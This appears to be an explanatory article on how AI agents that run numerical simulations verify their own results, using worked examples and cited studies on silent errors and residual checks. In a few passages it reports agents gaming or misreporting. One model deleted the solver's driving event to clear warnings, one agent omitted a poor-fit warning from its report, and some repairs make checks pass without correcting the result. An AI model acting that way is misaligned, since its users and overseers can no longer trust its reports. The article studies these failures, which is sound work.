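# How AI agents that run scientific simulations check their own results, and which errors the checks miss

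## Simulation agents and the ways a finished run can be wrong

A simulation agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to set up, run and revise numerical simulations with little or no human help. Engineers and scientists use such simulations to predict how air flows over a wing, how a part bends under load, how heat spreads or how atoms move. Many agents also decide whether a result is good enough to hand over. They check whether the numbers satisfy the equations, whether mass and energy balance, and whether a finer calculation gives the same answer. These tests catch many errors, but they miss some wrong results that look just like right ones. How far anyone can rely on an agent working alone depends on how often that happens.

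### What a numerical simulation computes

A simulation starts from governing equations, which describe the physics. In their review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026) write them in the general form F(x, t; u, ∂u/∂t, ∇u, …; λ) = 0, where u is the unknown field, such as the temperature at each place x and time t, and λ stands for coefficients such as conductivity. Initial conditions give the field at the start, and boundary conditions specify what happens at the edge of the region, such as a wall temperature or an inflow speed. Changing the equations, coefficients or conditions gives a different problem, usually with a different answer.

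A heated rod is a simple example. The rod has length 1 and conductivity k = 1, is heated evenly along its length at a rate q = 8, and is held at temperature 0 at both ends (omitting units). Once the temperature T has settled, it satisfies −kT″ = q, where T″ is the second derivative of T with respect to position x. This equation can be solved by hand, giving T = qx(1 − x)/(2k), which peaks in the middle of the rod at q/(8k) = 1.

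Most practical problems have no such formula, so a program computes values at a finite set of points, the mesh. Dividing the rod into four cells gives three interior points with unknown temperatures. At each one the equation becomes k(T_left − 2T + T_right)/h² = −q, where h is the spacing between points. The solver, the part of the program that finds the unknowns, gets 0.75, 1 and 0.75. These values are exact because the temperature profile is a parabola. In general the mesh solution differs from the exact one. This difference, the discretisation error, shrinks as the mesh gets finer. Problems that change with time also need a time step, and large problems need a solver that repeatedly improves a guess until little is left to correct. Post-processing then turns the computed values into the number or picture needed.

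Molecular dynamics uses no mesh. The program computes the force on every atom, advances all the atoms by a time step of around a femtosecond (fs, a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats this up to millions of times.

### What the agent does

Agents can run simulations because the major solvers take their instructions as text. A case for OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source program for fluid flow, is a directory of files. According to CFD Direct's *File structure of OpenFOAM cases*, one folder holds the mesh and physical properties, another holds the time step, discretisation schemes and solver tolerances, and a set of time folders holds the initial and boundary values. An agent writes these files, often by adapting a tutorial case, then starts the solver, reads the log and edits whatever seems wrong.

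Chiang and He (2026) explain in *False Summit and Silent Drift* that MOOSE, an open-source finite-element platform, represents each physical term in the equations as a separate code object. An agent that writes a MOOSE input file is therefore assembling the governing equations piece by piece. LAMMPS, a molecular-dynamics program, takes a script as input. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, describe a system called Paimon in which one language model splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialist agents. One of these agents writes LAMMPS scripts using the manual.

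GEOS, a simulator for underground flow and rock mechanics, accepts roughly 275 types of input element with nearly 3,000 attributes (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026, *Reliability by Architecture*). Many combinations of these will run, but only some represent the problem the user had in mind.

### Verification, validation and the request

Engineers separated two questions about simulations long before agents arrived. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, adopted Boehm and Blottner's wording, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Verification is a mathematical check that compares a computed solution with an exact or very accurate solution of the same equations, without experiments. Validation is a matter of physics and compares the computation with measurements. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification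 and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, trace the two terms to operations research, where people who modelled factories, economies and wars first argued over them, and then to a 1998 guide from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. In that guide, according to its abstract in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the required accuracy depends on the purpose, so a result is wrong only relative to some tolerance.

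Roache also distinguishes verifying a code from verifying a calculation. Tests may show that a program's error falls fourfold whenever the mesh spacing halves, but they give no estimate of the error in a new run on a different problem and mesh. An agent that uses OpenFOAM runs a heavily used code, but it still has to verify its own calculation.

When a user delegates a simulation to an agent, there is also the question of whether the setup matches the request, which the terms verification and validation cover awkwardly. Roache counts input data and boundary conditions as part of the model, so a wrong value there is a failure of validation, but validation can expose it only where there are measurements to compare with. Taverniers and colleagues treat agreement with the request separately, as fidelity, and check it before and after the run. This seems better for agents, since the person who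 knows what the problem was no longer enters the numbers.

### Where errors enter

An error can enter at any point between the request and the reported number. In the rod example, each small mistake below gives a tidy answer and no error message. The correct peak is 1.

| Where the error enters | A slip in the rod problem | Peak reported |
|---|---|---|
| Request as understood | One end insulated instead of held at 0 | 4 |
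| Equations | All the heat enters at the midpoint instead of along the length | 2 |
| Coefficients | k = 2 instead of k = 1 | 0.5 |
| Code | A loop leaves the heat source out at the last interior point (four cells) | 0.75 |
| Mesh | Three cells, so that no point falls on the middle | 0.89 |
| Solver | Simple iteration from zero, stopped after three sweeps (four cells) | 0.63 |
| Post-processing | Mean temperature reported as the peak | 0.67 |

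Using a well-tested solver prevents only some of these errors. Roache concludes that even with a verified code, mistakes can enter through the problem setup, the benchmark that a user builds for comparison, and the reading of the results. An agent takes over all three tasks from the user.

Recorded cases from agents fit the same list. Chiang and He followed a researcher with no experience of MOOSE who used two AI assistants, GPT and Claude, to model graphene growing from methane on copper foil in a tube furnace. The gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvin as it enters, which changes its density about fourfold. Without guidance from the literature, both assistants chose the transport term ∇·(uY), which suits a gas of constant density, instead of ∇·(ρuY), where u is velocity, Y the methane fraction and ρ the density. The runs converged but showed a false dip in methane around the foil. Real chemistry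 would consume the gas in the same place, so nobody could have identified the error by looking at the plot. Chiang and He call such a result a false summit.

In the same project, GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 metres per second when the correct value was 3.45. The check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its magnitude, so the wrong value passed and remained through thirteen more prompts. The paper's term for this is silent drift. The evidence comes from one researcher's project with models from the first half of 2026, so it can show that these failures happen but provides little evidence of how often.

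Solver settings can also make a finished run wrong. Taverniers and colleagues raised the initial time step of a GEOS run from a thousand seconds to a million and switched off a routine that damps the solver's corrections. The run finished and passed every physics check, but its fields differed from the original run's by up to 8.57%, against a tolerance of 1%. Post-processing can produce a wrong figure even when the simulation is correct. Park and colleagues asked their LAMMPS agent, in its simplest configuration, to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. In 99 of 100 scripts, the agent chose an option that subtracts the average drift of the lithium ions alone, when the task called for subtracting the drift of the whole system.

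### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues sort errors by how they affect the result and whether anyone would notice. A benign error departs from the instructions without making the physics wrong. A loud error crashes the run or gives obviously wrong output, as when an agent sets the temperature to 3,000 kelvin instead of 300. A silent error lets the run finish and produces plausible data based on wrong physics.

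Their example is a simulation for which the user asks for a time step of 2 fs. If the agent sets 1 fs, it wastes computing time but the result is still valid, so the error is benign. At 10 fs, the simulation crashes immediately. The most dangerous of the three values is 3 fs, because the run finishes but the thermodynamics is wrong and nothing in the output shows it.

Park and colleagues had Paimon compute lithium diffusivity from start to finish 30 times. Human experts found no errors in 22 runs, benign errors in 4 and silent errors in 4. There were no loud errors, so every wrong result that reached the user looked fine. A single agent with the same knowledge and tools produced 12 silent errors and one loud one in 30 runs. These samples are small and cover only one task with GPT-5, a model from 2025. Four silent errors in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 30%.

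Whether an error is silent can also depend on what the agent tells the user. In four of Paimon's runs, the straight-line fit used to calculate the diffusivity fell just short of the required quality, but the agent reported the diffusivity anyway. In three of the reports, the agent mentioned the poor fit and recommended a longer simulation, and the graders called those errors benign. In the fourth, it left out the warning, and the graders called the error silent.

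Agents are better at fixing errors that produce a message than silent ones, because the message guides the repair. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), a test of coding agents on OpenFOAM, agents could often use the error log to fix missing files and bad syntax unaided, but errors without a message still needed a person. An agent that keeps repairing until the messages stop will therefore tend to keep the silent errors it started with, and it may add more. During development, Taverniers and colleagues saw a language model rewrite an input file to remove some warnings and delete the event that drove the solver, so the simulator exited without computing any time steps. For this reason, *AutoMOOSE* (2026), a framework for running MOOSE with agents, treats whether a run executed and whether to believe its results as separate questions.

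### Why no checker gives a final verdict

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Passing that check establishes the theorem as stated. According to Wan and colleagues, a multi-agent system at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, can develop infinite velocities in finite time under smooth forcing, and Lean verified the proof. An OpenFOAM run on the same family of equations produces a table of approximate numbers, and no existing program can certify the table in that way.

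A proof checker takes its assumptions as given, which is part of the difficulty. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), two AI agents answered four everyday scientific questions, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool to 60 °C, with Lean proofs of up to 428 lines. A person had to read at most 97 of those lines, but they were the ones that held the assumptions and the conclusion, and the runs took between one and six rounds of human review. Lean can confirm that a cooling time follows from a heat-loss law, but not that the law holds for a particular cup in a particular room.

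The rest of the difficulty lies in the computation. People simulate because they lack the exact solution, so they usually have nothing to compare the result with. Oberkampf and Trucano point out that highly accurate solutions exist only for simplified problems and that nobody can prove a complex code free of errors, so tests provide evidence only about the cases tested. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, links progress to whether a trustworthy automatic verifier exists and finds that the most credible systems use a simulator or another physics tool as the verifier. This works well for an agent that designs a chip, but less well for a simulation agent, because the simulator's output is what needs checking.

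The remaining checks are partial because each tests a condition that any correct solution must satisfy but a wrong one may also satisfy.

### A wrong rod that passes

Suppose the user asks for the rod with k = 1, but the agent writes k = 2 in the code. The computed profile is T = 2x(1 − x), so the reported peak is 0.5, half the true value. The agent then runs its checks on this result.

- Equation residual (what is left over when the solution goes back into the equation): T″ is −4, so kT″ + q = 2 × (−4) + 8 = 0.
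- Energy balance: the temperature slope at each end is 2, and 2 × 2 = 4 units of heat leave there. The two ends together lose 8, which is what the source supplies.
- Boundary conditions: both ends are at 0.
- Mesh refinement: 4, 8 and 16 cells all give a peak of 0.5.

Each of these checks works correctly and still misses the wrong k. The energy balance passes because in a steady state all the heat has to leave through the ends, whatever the conductivity. Doubling k halves the slope, so their product stays the same. The residual does depend on k, but the agent computes it with the same wrong value that the solver used. With k = 1, the residual would have been 4. Refinement shows that the answer has converged, but to the solution of a different problem. Even the textbook formula q/(8k) doesn't help if the agent uses its own k. To catch the error, a person or a program has to go back to the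 request and read that k was 1.

Taverniers and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of carbon dioxide storage. The request was to inject 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days and then monitor the site, without injection, until day 3,650. The generated input files set the rate at 10 or 5 kilograms per second and continued injection past the stopping date. In each simulation the increase in stored gas matched the amount injected, so the mass-balance check passed. A run at 10 kilograms per second that continued to the last day would store 12.5 times the mass requested. Comparing the rate and stopping time in the input file with those in the request exposes the error. The team added that comparison and used fixed rules instead of the language model to construct the injection schedule. Five further runs then passed all the checks.

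## How a self-checking loop works, step by step

Taverniers and colleagues caught their injection errors by adding one comparison to a cycle that already contained several checks. Most simulation agents follow a cycle of this kind, whichever solver they use. In outline, with the usual judge beside each step:

```
spec  = interpret(request)              # language model, sometimes the user
setup = write_files(spec)               # language model or fixed template
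repeat up to N times:
    faults = check_before_run(setup)    # mostly fixed code
    if no faults:
        output = run_solver(setup)
        faults = check_log(output)      # fixed code
               + check_output(output)   # fixed code, the same model, another

# model, or criteria a person wrote
    if no faults: return output         # accepted
    cause = diagnose(faults)            # language model or lookup table
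    spec, setup = repair(cause)         # language model or fixed rule
return failure, or the best attempt so far
```

The first line matters a great deal because later checks usually compare the result with the specification, not with the user's words. In AutoMOOSE, a language model turns the request into a structured plan. Ordinary code rejects a plan in the wrong format, but a misread temperature in the right format gets through. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs OpenFOAM studies from the literature search to a draft paper. The system checks specifications for missing boundary conditions and inconsistent units, and a language model rewrites any that fail. A person still has to confirm that the rewritten specification describes the intended study. In *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and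 Explanation*, Park, Moon and Ryu (2025) add a clarification step before the loop for vague requests, and report success on all twelve test tasks.

Checks before the run take little computation and are mostly mechanical. AutoMOOSE, for example, does not write an input file if the mesh is too coarse to resolve the boundaries between crystals. After the run, it searches the solver's log for the line that marks a finished calculation. It can't rely on warnings alone, because a successful run may fail to converge at one time step, then retry with a shorter step and continue.

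Systems differ most in how they check the output. Fixed code can measure an imbalance, and a language model can read a script or look at a picture. If the model that wrote the simulation also judges it, the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both the simulation and the check.

Systems also differ in what they do when corrections fail. AutoMOOSE allows three corrections per task and then flags the failure to the user. The system in *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) stops after ten rounds, or after three without improvement, and returns its best attempt even if that attempt fell short of the passing score.

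### AutoMOOSE and its Skeptic

AutoMOOSE is a useful case to follow closely because its developers published the result of every test on every task. Its main application is grain growth in copper. A piece of metal consists of many small crystals, called grains, and when it is hot the larger ones grow at the expense of the smaller ones. If N₀ grains are present at the start and N(t) remain at time t, theory for two dimensions predicts

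1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = kt.

A plot of 1/N against time should therefore give a straight line with slope k. The slope depends on temperature T as k ∝ exp(−Q/k_BT), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and Q is the activation energy, the barrier that atoms must overcome for a grain boundary to move.

From one request in ordinary language, a chain of agents plans the simulation, writes the MOOSE input, runs it, confirms that it finished and fits the line. The last agent, the Skeptic, then tries to falsify the result. It applies four tests to each grain-growth run:

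- The run reached the requested end time.
- The number of grains never rose.
- The starting number of grains matches the number requested.
- The plot of 1/N is close to a straight line with a positive slope. The criterion is an R² of at least 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

A fifth test compares runs at different temperatures. For a second problem, the separation of an iron–chromium alloy, the Skeptic uses other tests, including one that checks whether chromium is conserved. The only run of this problem passed them.

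The developers gave the system 25 grain-growth tasks, and it wrote a readable input file for each. In 19 tasks, the simulation finished and the number of grains fell. Of those 19, 15 passed all the Skeptic's tests, including the straight-line test. *AutoMOOSE* calls these 15 fully credible.

Six of the ten failures came from two defects in the input-file generator. Four tasks used an alternative form of the equations, for which the generator wrote placeholder material constants instead of copper's. This made the grain boundaries far too mobile. The other two tasks were three-dimensional, and the generator gave them time-step settings from two-dimensional runs, which were too aggressive. The developers later corrected both defects and confirmed the fixes with reruns, but the figure of 15 predates the corrections.

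The abstract attributes the unsuccessful cases to these two defects, but they don't explain the other four. Those runs finished, lost grains as expected and missed only the straight-line criterion, with R² between 0.75 and 0.89. They may well be correct, because the number of grains falls in whole steps and a run with few grains gives a ragged line. In a separate comparison with 15 grains, simulations from human-written input files had an R² of 0.75 at 450 kelvin and 0.80 at 600 kelvin. The Skeptic would have rejected those too.

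The same test was also too lenient. Three of the four runs with placeholder constants had an R² of 0.92. A wrong mobility changes the slope of the line but not its straightness, just as the wrong conductivity in the rod left the energy balance intact. These runs failed because they didn't finish in time. None of the four tests on a single run checks whether k has the right size.

The Skeptic and the benchmark use the same decisive criterion for a pass, an R² of 0.90, so they could hardly disagree, although the paper presents their agreement as independent support. The starting number of grains also doesn't match the requests. Eight of the published requests ask for 24, 40, 50, 75, 100 or 200 grains, but every run in the table of outcomes starts with 20 or 30. Either the system received different requests from the published ones, or the Skeptic compared the grain count with something other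 than the request.

Among the runs that finished, the Skeptic rejected only the four with ragged lines, so the benchmark contains no case in which the Skeptic's physics tests caught a finished run known to be wrong. The tests may still be useful, but their miss rate is unknown.

The activation energy, Q, gives better evidence about the system as a whole. The developers set Q to 0.230 electronvolts (eV) and generated 1,000 runs with five grain counts, five temperatures and up to 40 random starting patterns for each combination. They found k at each temperature and recovered Q from the slope of ln k against 1/T. A first attempt with 15 grains gave 0.296 eV, about 29% too high, and human-written inputs gave 0.267 eV. Small systems inflate the value, but extrapolating to large ones gave 0.228 eV, within 1% of the value they had set.

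This agreement is good evidence that every step from input file to final fit preserves the temperature dependence. But 0.230 was an input, so the agreement can't show that it is the right value for copper. A misread Q would have passed this check, like the wrong k in the rod.

The developers also ran an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. On eight core tasks, the full pipeline produced valid input every time, while the language model Claude Opus 4.8 on its own did so on between three and seven. The score measures only whether MOOSE can read the file, and a deterministic generator writes the pipeline's files. The comparison therefore shows the value of a good template but not whether the Skeptic helps.

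### PhysVEC and tests written for each task

The Skeptic has one set of tests for each type of physics. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysVEC, a system that uses tests people prepare for each task. PhysVEC tries to reproduce figures from published papers about large numbers of interacting quantum particles. The benchmark has 100 such tasks from 21 papers.

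In PhysVEC, an author agent must first write its script as a set of small functions, such as one that builds the lattice and one that defines the Hamiltonian (the expression for the system's energy). A programming verifier runs each function alone, then in increasingly long chains. If each function works with probability r, a script with n functions works with probability about rⁿ, so ten functions that are each 95% reliable give a working script only about 60% of the time. Testing the functions separately exposes all the broken ones in one round, whereas an ordinary repair loop runs the whole script, fixes the first error it meets and starts again.

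In tests with four language models from 2025, ordinary loops usually got fewer than half the scripts to run within eight rounds. Access to software manuals helped, but the loops still rarely got more than three quarters of the scripts to run. With PhysVEC, every script ran in most combinations of model and topic. PhysVEC also did much better than its author agent did without the verifier, a comparison that isolates the effect of the programming checks.

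A script that runs can still describe the wrong system. In one task, two ordinary loops produced working scripts for electrons on a pair of coupled chains, but one had the wrong number of particles and the other had the wrong terms for electrons hopping between sites. PhysVEC has a scientific verifier for errors like these. A language model first compares the script with a rubric, a list of what the physical system, method and parameters should be. It then runs variants of the script on cases with known answers, such as systems small enough to solve exactly. Finally, it tightens the numerical settings until the result stops changing.

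In one worked example, the task was to compute the density of electrons in a bowl-shaped trap. The model compared the script with the rubric, a description that people had prepared, and found two physics errors: the trap depth was wrong, and the density had not been rescaled. The corrected script then passed all six known-answer tests, and the final figure closely matched the published one.

Deng and colleagues tested the scientific verifier on only five tasks, all using the same numerical method. With each of the four models, PhysVEC completed more of these tasks than the ordinary loops did. But the ordinary loops had neither verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much the physics checks added to the programming checks. The ordinary loops also lacked the rubric, which reveals much of the correct setup. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the scientific tests still rely on human expertise.

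### Checks that look at pictures

Engineers often spot a bad simulation by looking at it. Two of the systems copy this by giving pictures of the computed field to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

Shende and Camburn use a self-checking loop for short physics animations. Their system has Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the code, runs it, captures eight frames and asks the same model whether they meet a list of criteria, such as smooth wave motion or conservation of momentum in collisions. If the animation scores too low, a smaller model decides whether the requirements or the code caused the problem and sends the feedback to the agent responsible.

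In seven scenarios the average score was 91%, and six reached the pass mark of 85%. The visual check awarded those scores, so any error it missed counts as a success. The two researchers report no test of the pipeline with only the visual check removed. Their main baseline, a success rate of about 40%, comes from a 2023 study of GPT-4 on different problems. They also compared four animations with the output of a single model call and judged three of the single-call versions faulty, one of them with an obvious checkerboard pattern. This suggests that the pipeline as a whole helps, but the visual check is only one part of it.

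They do report a clear false alarm on an animation of the Gray–Scott model, in which chemicals react and spread to form patterns, and energy dissipates. They say the animation was correct, but the check marked it down for failing to conserve energy. An agent that followed this feedback would have made the physics worse.

In Somasekharan and colleagues' system, one agent decides which quantities to plot and another writes the plotting script. A vision-language model then checks that the plots are readable before looking for the expected flow features. To test this last step, the team took four cases that had passed and deliberately introduced errors into each in four ways.

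| Seeded fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| A requested output is missing | 4 of 4 |
| A reported quantity has the wrong magnitude | 4 of 4 |
| Output files hold zeros or invalid numbers | 4 of 4 |
| The run stopped too early | 2 of 4 |

The check missed two shortened runs because the team had changed the end time in the settings to match, so the pictures looked complete. Comparing each run's end time with the one in the request would have caught both.

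Two misses in 16 is a miss rate of 12.5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. The faults were also fairly easy to catch. Half were missing files or files full of zeros, which a few lines of ordinary code can find. None of the four fault categories covers a wrong boundary condition or coefficient that produces a believable field. The team included four undamaged cases as controls, but the results table omits them, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

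In normal use, the visual check did catch a problem in a comparison of four turbulence models for flow over a step. The main result in this task is how far downstream the flow reattaches to the wall. The extracted distances were all negative, and three models gave exactly the same value. The check attributed this to the post-processing, and the system declined to rank the models.

### What an imperfect check does to accepted results

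A user sees only the results that the loop accepts. What matters to them is the accepted-but-wrong rate, which depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of candidate results that are wrong before the check, m the miss rate (the share of wrong results that the check accepts) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of correct results that it rejects). Wrong results that pass make up pm of all candidates, and correct results that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The accepted-but-wrong rate is therefore

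pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose the check misses 20% of wrong results and rejects 5% of correct ones, so m = 0.2 and f = 0.05. Its effect on 1,000 candidates depends heavily on how many were wrong to begin with:

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates | 400 | 900 |
| Wrong and accepted | 80 | 180 |
| Correct and accepted | 570 | 95 |
| Accepted-but-wrong rate | 12% | 65% |

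Passing the check multiplies the odds that a result is wrong by m/(1 − f), which is about 0.21 in both columns. Odds of 2 to 3 fall to about 1 to 7, but odds of 9 to 1 fall only to about 2 to 1, so in the second case most accepted results are still wrong. A loop that does well on routine tutorial cases can therefore be unreliable on hard ones, even if its checks work equally well on both.

The miss rate, m, matters more than the false-alarm rate, f. In the first column, halving m to 0.1 lowers the accepted-but-wrong rate from 12% to under 7%. Raising f tenfold, to 0.5, increases that rate only from 12% to 21%, though it wastes a lot of computing time.

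### Why retrying doesn't help, and how repair can hurt

Retrying until the check passes does not make the accepted results more reliable if each attempt starts fresh with the same p, m and f. On the first attempt, the chance of accepting a wrong result is pm, and the chance of accepting a correct one is (1 − p)(1 − f). The loop reaches a second attempt only if the check rejects the first, which multiplies both chances by the probability of rejection. Each later attempt multiplies them by that probability again, so the ratio of wrong to correct among accepted results never changes.

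Retrying increases the number of tasks that end with an accepted result. At p = 0.9, with a single attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, the agent accepts 180 wrong results and 95 correct ones, and reports failure on the other 725 tasks. With up to ten attempts per task, about 960 tasks end with an accepted result, and about 630 of those results are wrong.

When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying raises the share of accepted results that are wrong. For example, with equal numbers of easy tasks (p = 0.4) and hard tasks (p = 0.9), 28% of accepted results are wrong after one attempt per task. The rate is not higher because the check rejects most results from the hard tasks. If the loop retries until every task passes, the hard tasks make up half of the accepted results and the rate rises to 39%.

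Real attempts are also not independent, because a model that misreads a request once will often misread it again. If the check can't detect the mistake, the first attempt passes and the loop never retries.

Repair differs from a fresh attempt because the agent knows what the check flagged. This can lower p, which is the purpose of the loop. It can also raise m, because repairs leave silent errors in place, and some may turn an error the check can detect into one it can't.

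In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates at p = 0.4, the check catches 320 of the 400 wrong results and sends them for repair. If every repair corrects the result, only the 80 missed results remain wrong, and the accepted-but-wrong rate falls from 12% to about 8%. If a quarter of the repairs make the result pass without correcting it, 160 results are wrong and all of them pass, so m rises from 0.2 to 1. The accepted-but-wrong rate is then about 17%, even though the share of wrong candidates has dropped from 40% to 16%. The user gets more correct results than without repair, but also twice as many wrong ones. With these numbers, repair makes accepted results less trustworthy once more than about one repair in eight fails to correct the result.

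Nobody has measured that share for a simulation agent, as far as these papers show, but two systems illustrate how cosmetic repairs could arise. When a run fails to converge, the correction prompt in *AutoMOOSE* loosens the solver's relative tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The run is then more likely to finish, but the solver error may be a hundred times larger. In Shende and Camburn's system, complex simulations typically exceeded a 30-second time limit at first, and the model reduced the computation until they fitted. Shende and Camburn say that the physics stayed accurate, but their evidence is mainly the visual check.

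Somasekharan and colleagues forbid the agent to switch to a different experiment, change the variable under study or relax the success criteria to make a failing case pass. Their system can still reuse numerical settings from a similar case that worked, and they leave a person to judge whether such a repair has changed the experiment.

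## Residual checks and why a small residual can hide a large error

The tolerance that AutoMOOSE loosens when a run won't converge is a limit on the residual, the amount by which a computed solution fails to satisfy its equations. Residuals suit agents because an agent can compute them from the solution and the equations, without a reference answer. But users want to know the error, which is how far the computed solution is from the true one, and the error can be large even when the residual is small.

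### Two quantities called the residual

An agent's report may use "residual" for either of two quantities. *A Numerical Study of Boson Star Binaries* (Mundim, 2010), a thesis on simulating pairs of hypothetical stars, gives notation that helps separate them. The differential equation is Lu = f, where L stands for the derivatives and other operations on the unknown field u, and f stands for the sources. On a mesh with spacing h, this becomes a set of algebraic equations, L_h u_h = f_h. The solver's current approximation to u_h is ũ.

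| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Algebraic residual | What ũ leaves over in the mesh equations: L_h ũ − f_h |
| Equation residual | What the computed field leaves over in the differential equation: Lũ − f |
| Truncation error | What the exact solution leaves over in the mesh equations: L_h u − f_h |
| Solution error | The computed solution minus the exact one: u_h − u |

The user cares about the solution error, but without an exact solution an agent can compute only the two residuals.

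The solver calculates the algebraic residual at each iteration, prints it in the log and stops once it falls below the tolerance, so the agent only has to read the log to check it. The residual shows whether the program has solved the equations on its mesh. It can fall to the level of rounding error even when the mesh is far too coarse for the problem.

The equation residual takes more work to compute because it requires derivatives, which a list of values at mesh points doesn't include. The agent has to estimate them, for example with finite differences or by fitting smooth curves. These estimates add their own error, so even values taken from the exact solution usually give a nonzero residual.

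*PDE-SHARP* (Fazliani and Udell, 2025) includes an example of this difference. In that system, language models write solvers, and three more models, acting as judges, revise them over several rounds. One problem described a substance that reacts and spreads around a ring, so the right end of the mesh joins the left. The judges switched to a method that needs a matrix solver at every step, and they chose a direct solver that cannot represent the join. The error rose from 0.185 to 0.301, partly because of that choice. Such a solver satisfies its own matrix equations almost perfectly, so the algebraic residual would have been very small, even though an equation residual computed across the join would have been large.

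### How agents use the equation residual

Du, Sun and Yang (2026), in *AutoNumerics*, describe a system in which GPT-4.1 agents plan, write and debug a solver for an equation that the user states in words. If the exact solution is known, the system measures the relative error directly. If not, it falls back on the relative equation residual,

‖L(u) − f‖ / (‖f‖ + 10⁻¹²),

where the double bars stand for overall size across the region. Of 24 test problems, 19 had an explicit exact solution and one had an implicit formula to check against. The other four had only the residual. It was about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the viscous Burgers equation, a simple model of flow with steep fronts, and between 0.001 and 0.0022 for the other three.

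A residual of 0.002 does not mean an error of 0.2%. For two of the problems with exact solutions, comparison with those solutions revealed relative errors of 61% and 98%. Du and colleagues list no residuals for those two, so the results don't show whether the fallback check would have caught the errors. Comparing the residuals with the known errors would have shown how much to trust the results for the other four problems.

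The system also uses residuals to choose between candidate solvers. In one worked example, a steady flow carries a pattern across a two-dimensional region. The planning agents scored a high-resolution scheme highest, but its residual was 1.75 × 10⁻³, compared with 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a medium-resolution scheme with a different time-stepping method. The planners' second choice became unstable, and its residual reached 3 × 10⁴. The system picked the scheme with the smallest residual, which was clearly better than trusting the planners' scores.

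There are two weak points. The generated solver has to compute and return its own residual, so the two can share a mistake, although the system does test whether the returned values are valid. The other weak point is that an equation such as the one in the worked example has no source term, and a field of zeros satisfies it exactly. Only the starting pattern rules that field out. An equation residual therefore means little unless the agent also checks the initial and boundary conditions. (The printed formula has trouble here too. With f = 0 it divides by 10⁻¹², so the developers presumably scaled the residuals in this example differently.)

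In the main *PDE-SHARP* experiments, the judges saw each solver's error against a reference solution. Fazliani and Udell also tried giving them the equation residual instead, or no numbers at all. Reference feedback led to the smallest errors against the reference, but on a simple transport problem it led the judges to drop the exact formula they had started with. They replaced it with a numerical scheme that matched the reference data more closely. The exact formula appeared to be wrong by about 0.001 because the reference data came from a numerical scheme with errors of its own. Measured by the equation residual, the exact formula would have been the better choice.

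The paper also lists checks that GPT-4o proposed for each equation, and leaves their use to future work. The proposals for Darcy flow, in which fluid seeps through porous rock, are more informative than a single overall residual. The equation is −∇·(a∇u) = β, where u is pressure, a is how easily the rock lets fluid through and β is the source. One check adds the source inside each mesh cell to the net flow in through its edges, which should give zero. Another measures the jump in flow between neighbouring cells, since fluid leaving one cell should enter the next at the same rate.

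The jumps matter because many solvers approximate pressure with a linear function in each cell. If a is constant within a cell, the second derivatives of that function are zero, so the residual inside the cell is just β, however accurate the solution is. Most of the information about the error is then in the jumps at the cell edges.

### How a tiny residual can go with a large error

Textbooks on numerical analysis often use this pair of equations:

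0.780x + 0.563y = 0.217
0.913x + 0.659y = 0.254

The exact solution is x = 1, y = −1. Suppose two agents return different answers.

| Answer | Leftovers in the two equations | Size of residual | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.999, −1.001) | 0.001343 and 0.001572 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| (0.341, −0.087) | 0.000001 and 0 | 0.000001 | 1.13 |

The answer (0.341, −0.087) has a residual about 2,000 times smaller than the other answer's, so anyone choosing by residual would take it, but its error is about 800 times larger. The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, with slopes of −1.38544 and −1.38543, so a point can lie almost exactly on both lines and still be far from where they cross.

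The general result takes three lines. Let Ax = b be the system, x̂ the candidate answer and r = b − Ax̂ its residual. Since b = Ax, the residual equals A(x − x̂), so the error is A⁻¹r and its size is at most ‖A⁻¹‖‖r‖. Also, ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖‖x‖. Combining the two gives

‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ · ‖r‖/‖b‖, where κ = ‖A‖‖A⁻¹‖.

The relative error is at most the condition number, κ, times the relative residual. Here κ is about 2.2 million. For (0.341, −0.087), the relative residual is 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound is 6.6, while the actual relative error is 0.8. For (0.999, −1.001), the bound is more than 13,000, but the actual relative error is 0.001. So when the condition number is large, a small residual is weak evidence that an answer is right, though the answer may still be accurate.

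Simulation matrices are rarely this extreme, but their condition number κ grows as the mesh gets finer. For steady heat conduction in one dimension with n equal cells, κ is about 0.4n², or 400,000 for 1,000 cells. Stopping the solver at a relative residual of 10⁻⁶ then guarantees only that the relative error is below 0.4. The real error is usually much smaller, but this bound quadruples each time an agent halves the cell spacing without tightening the tolerance.

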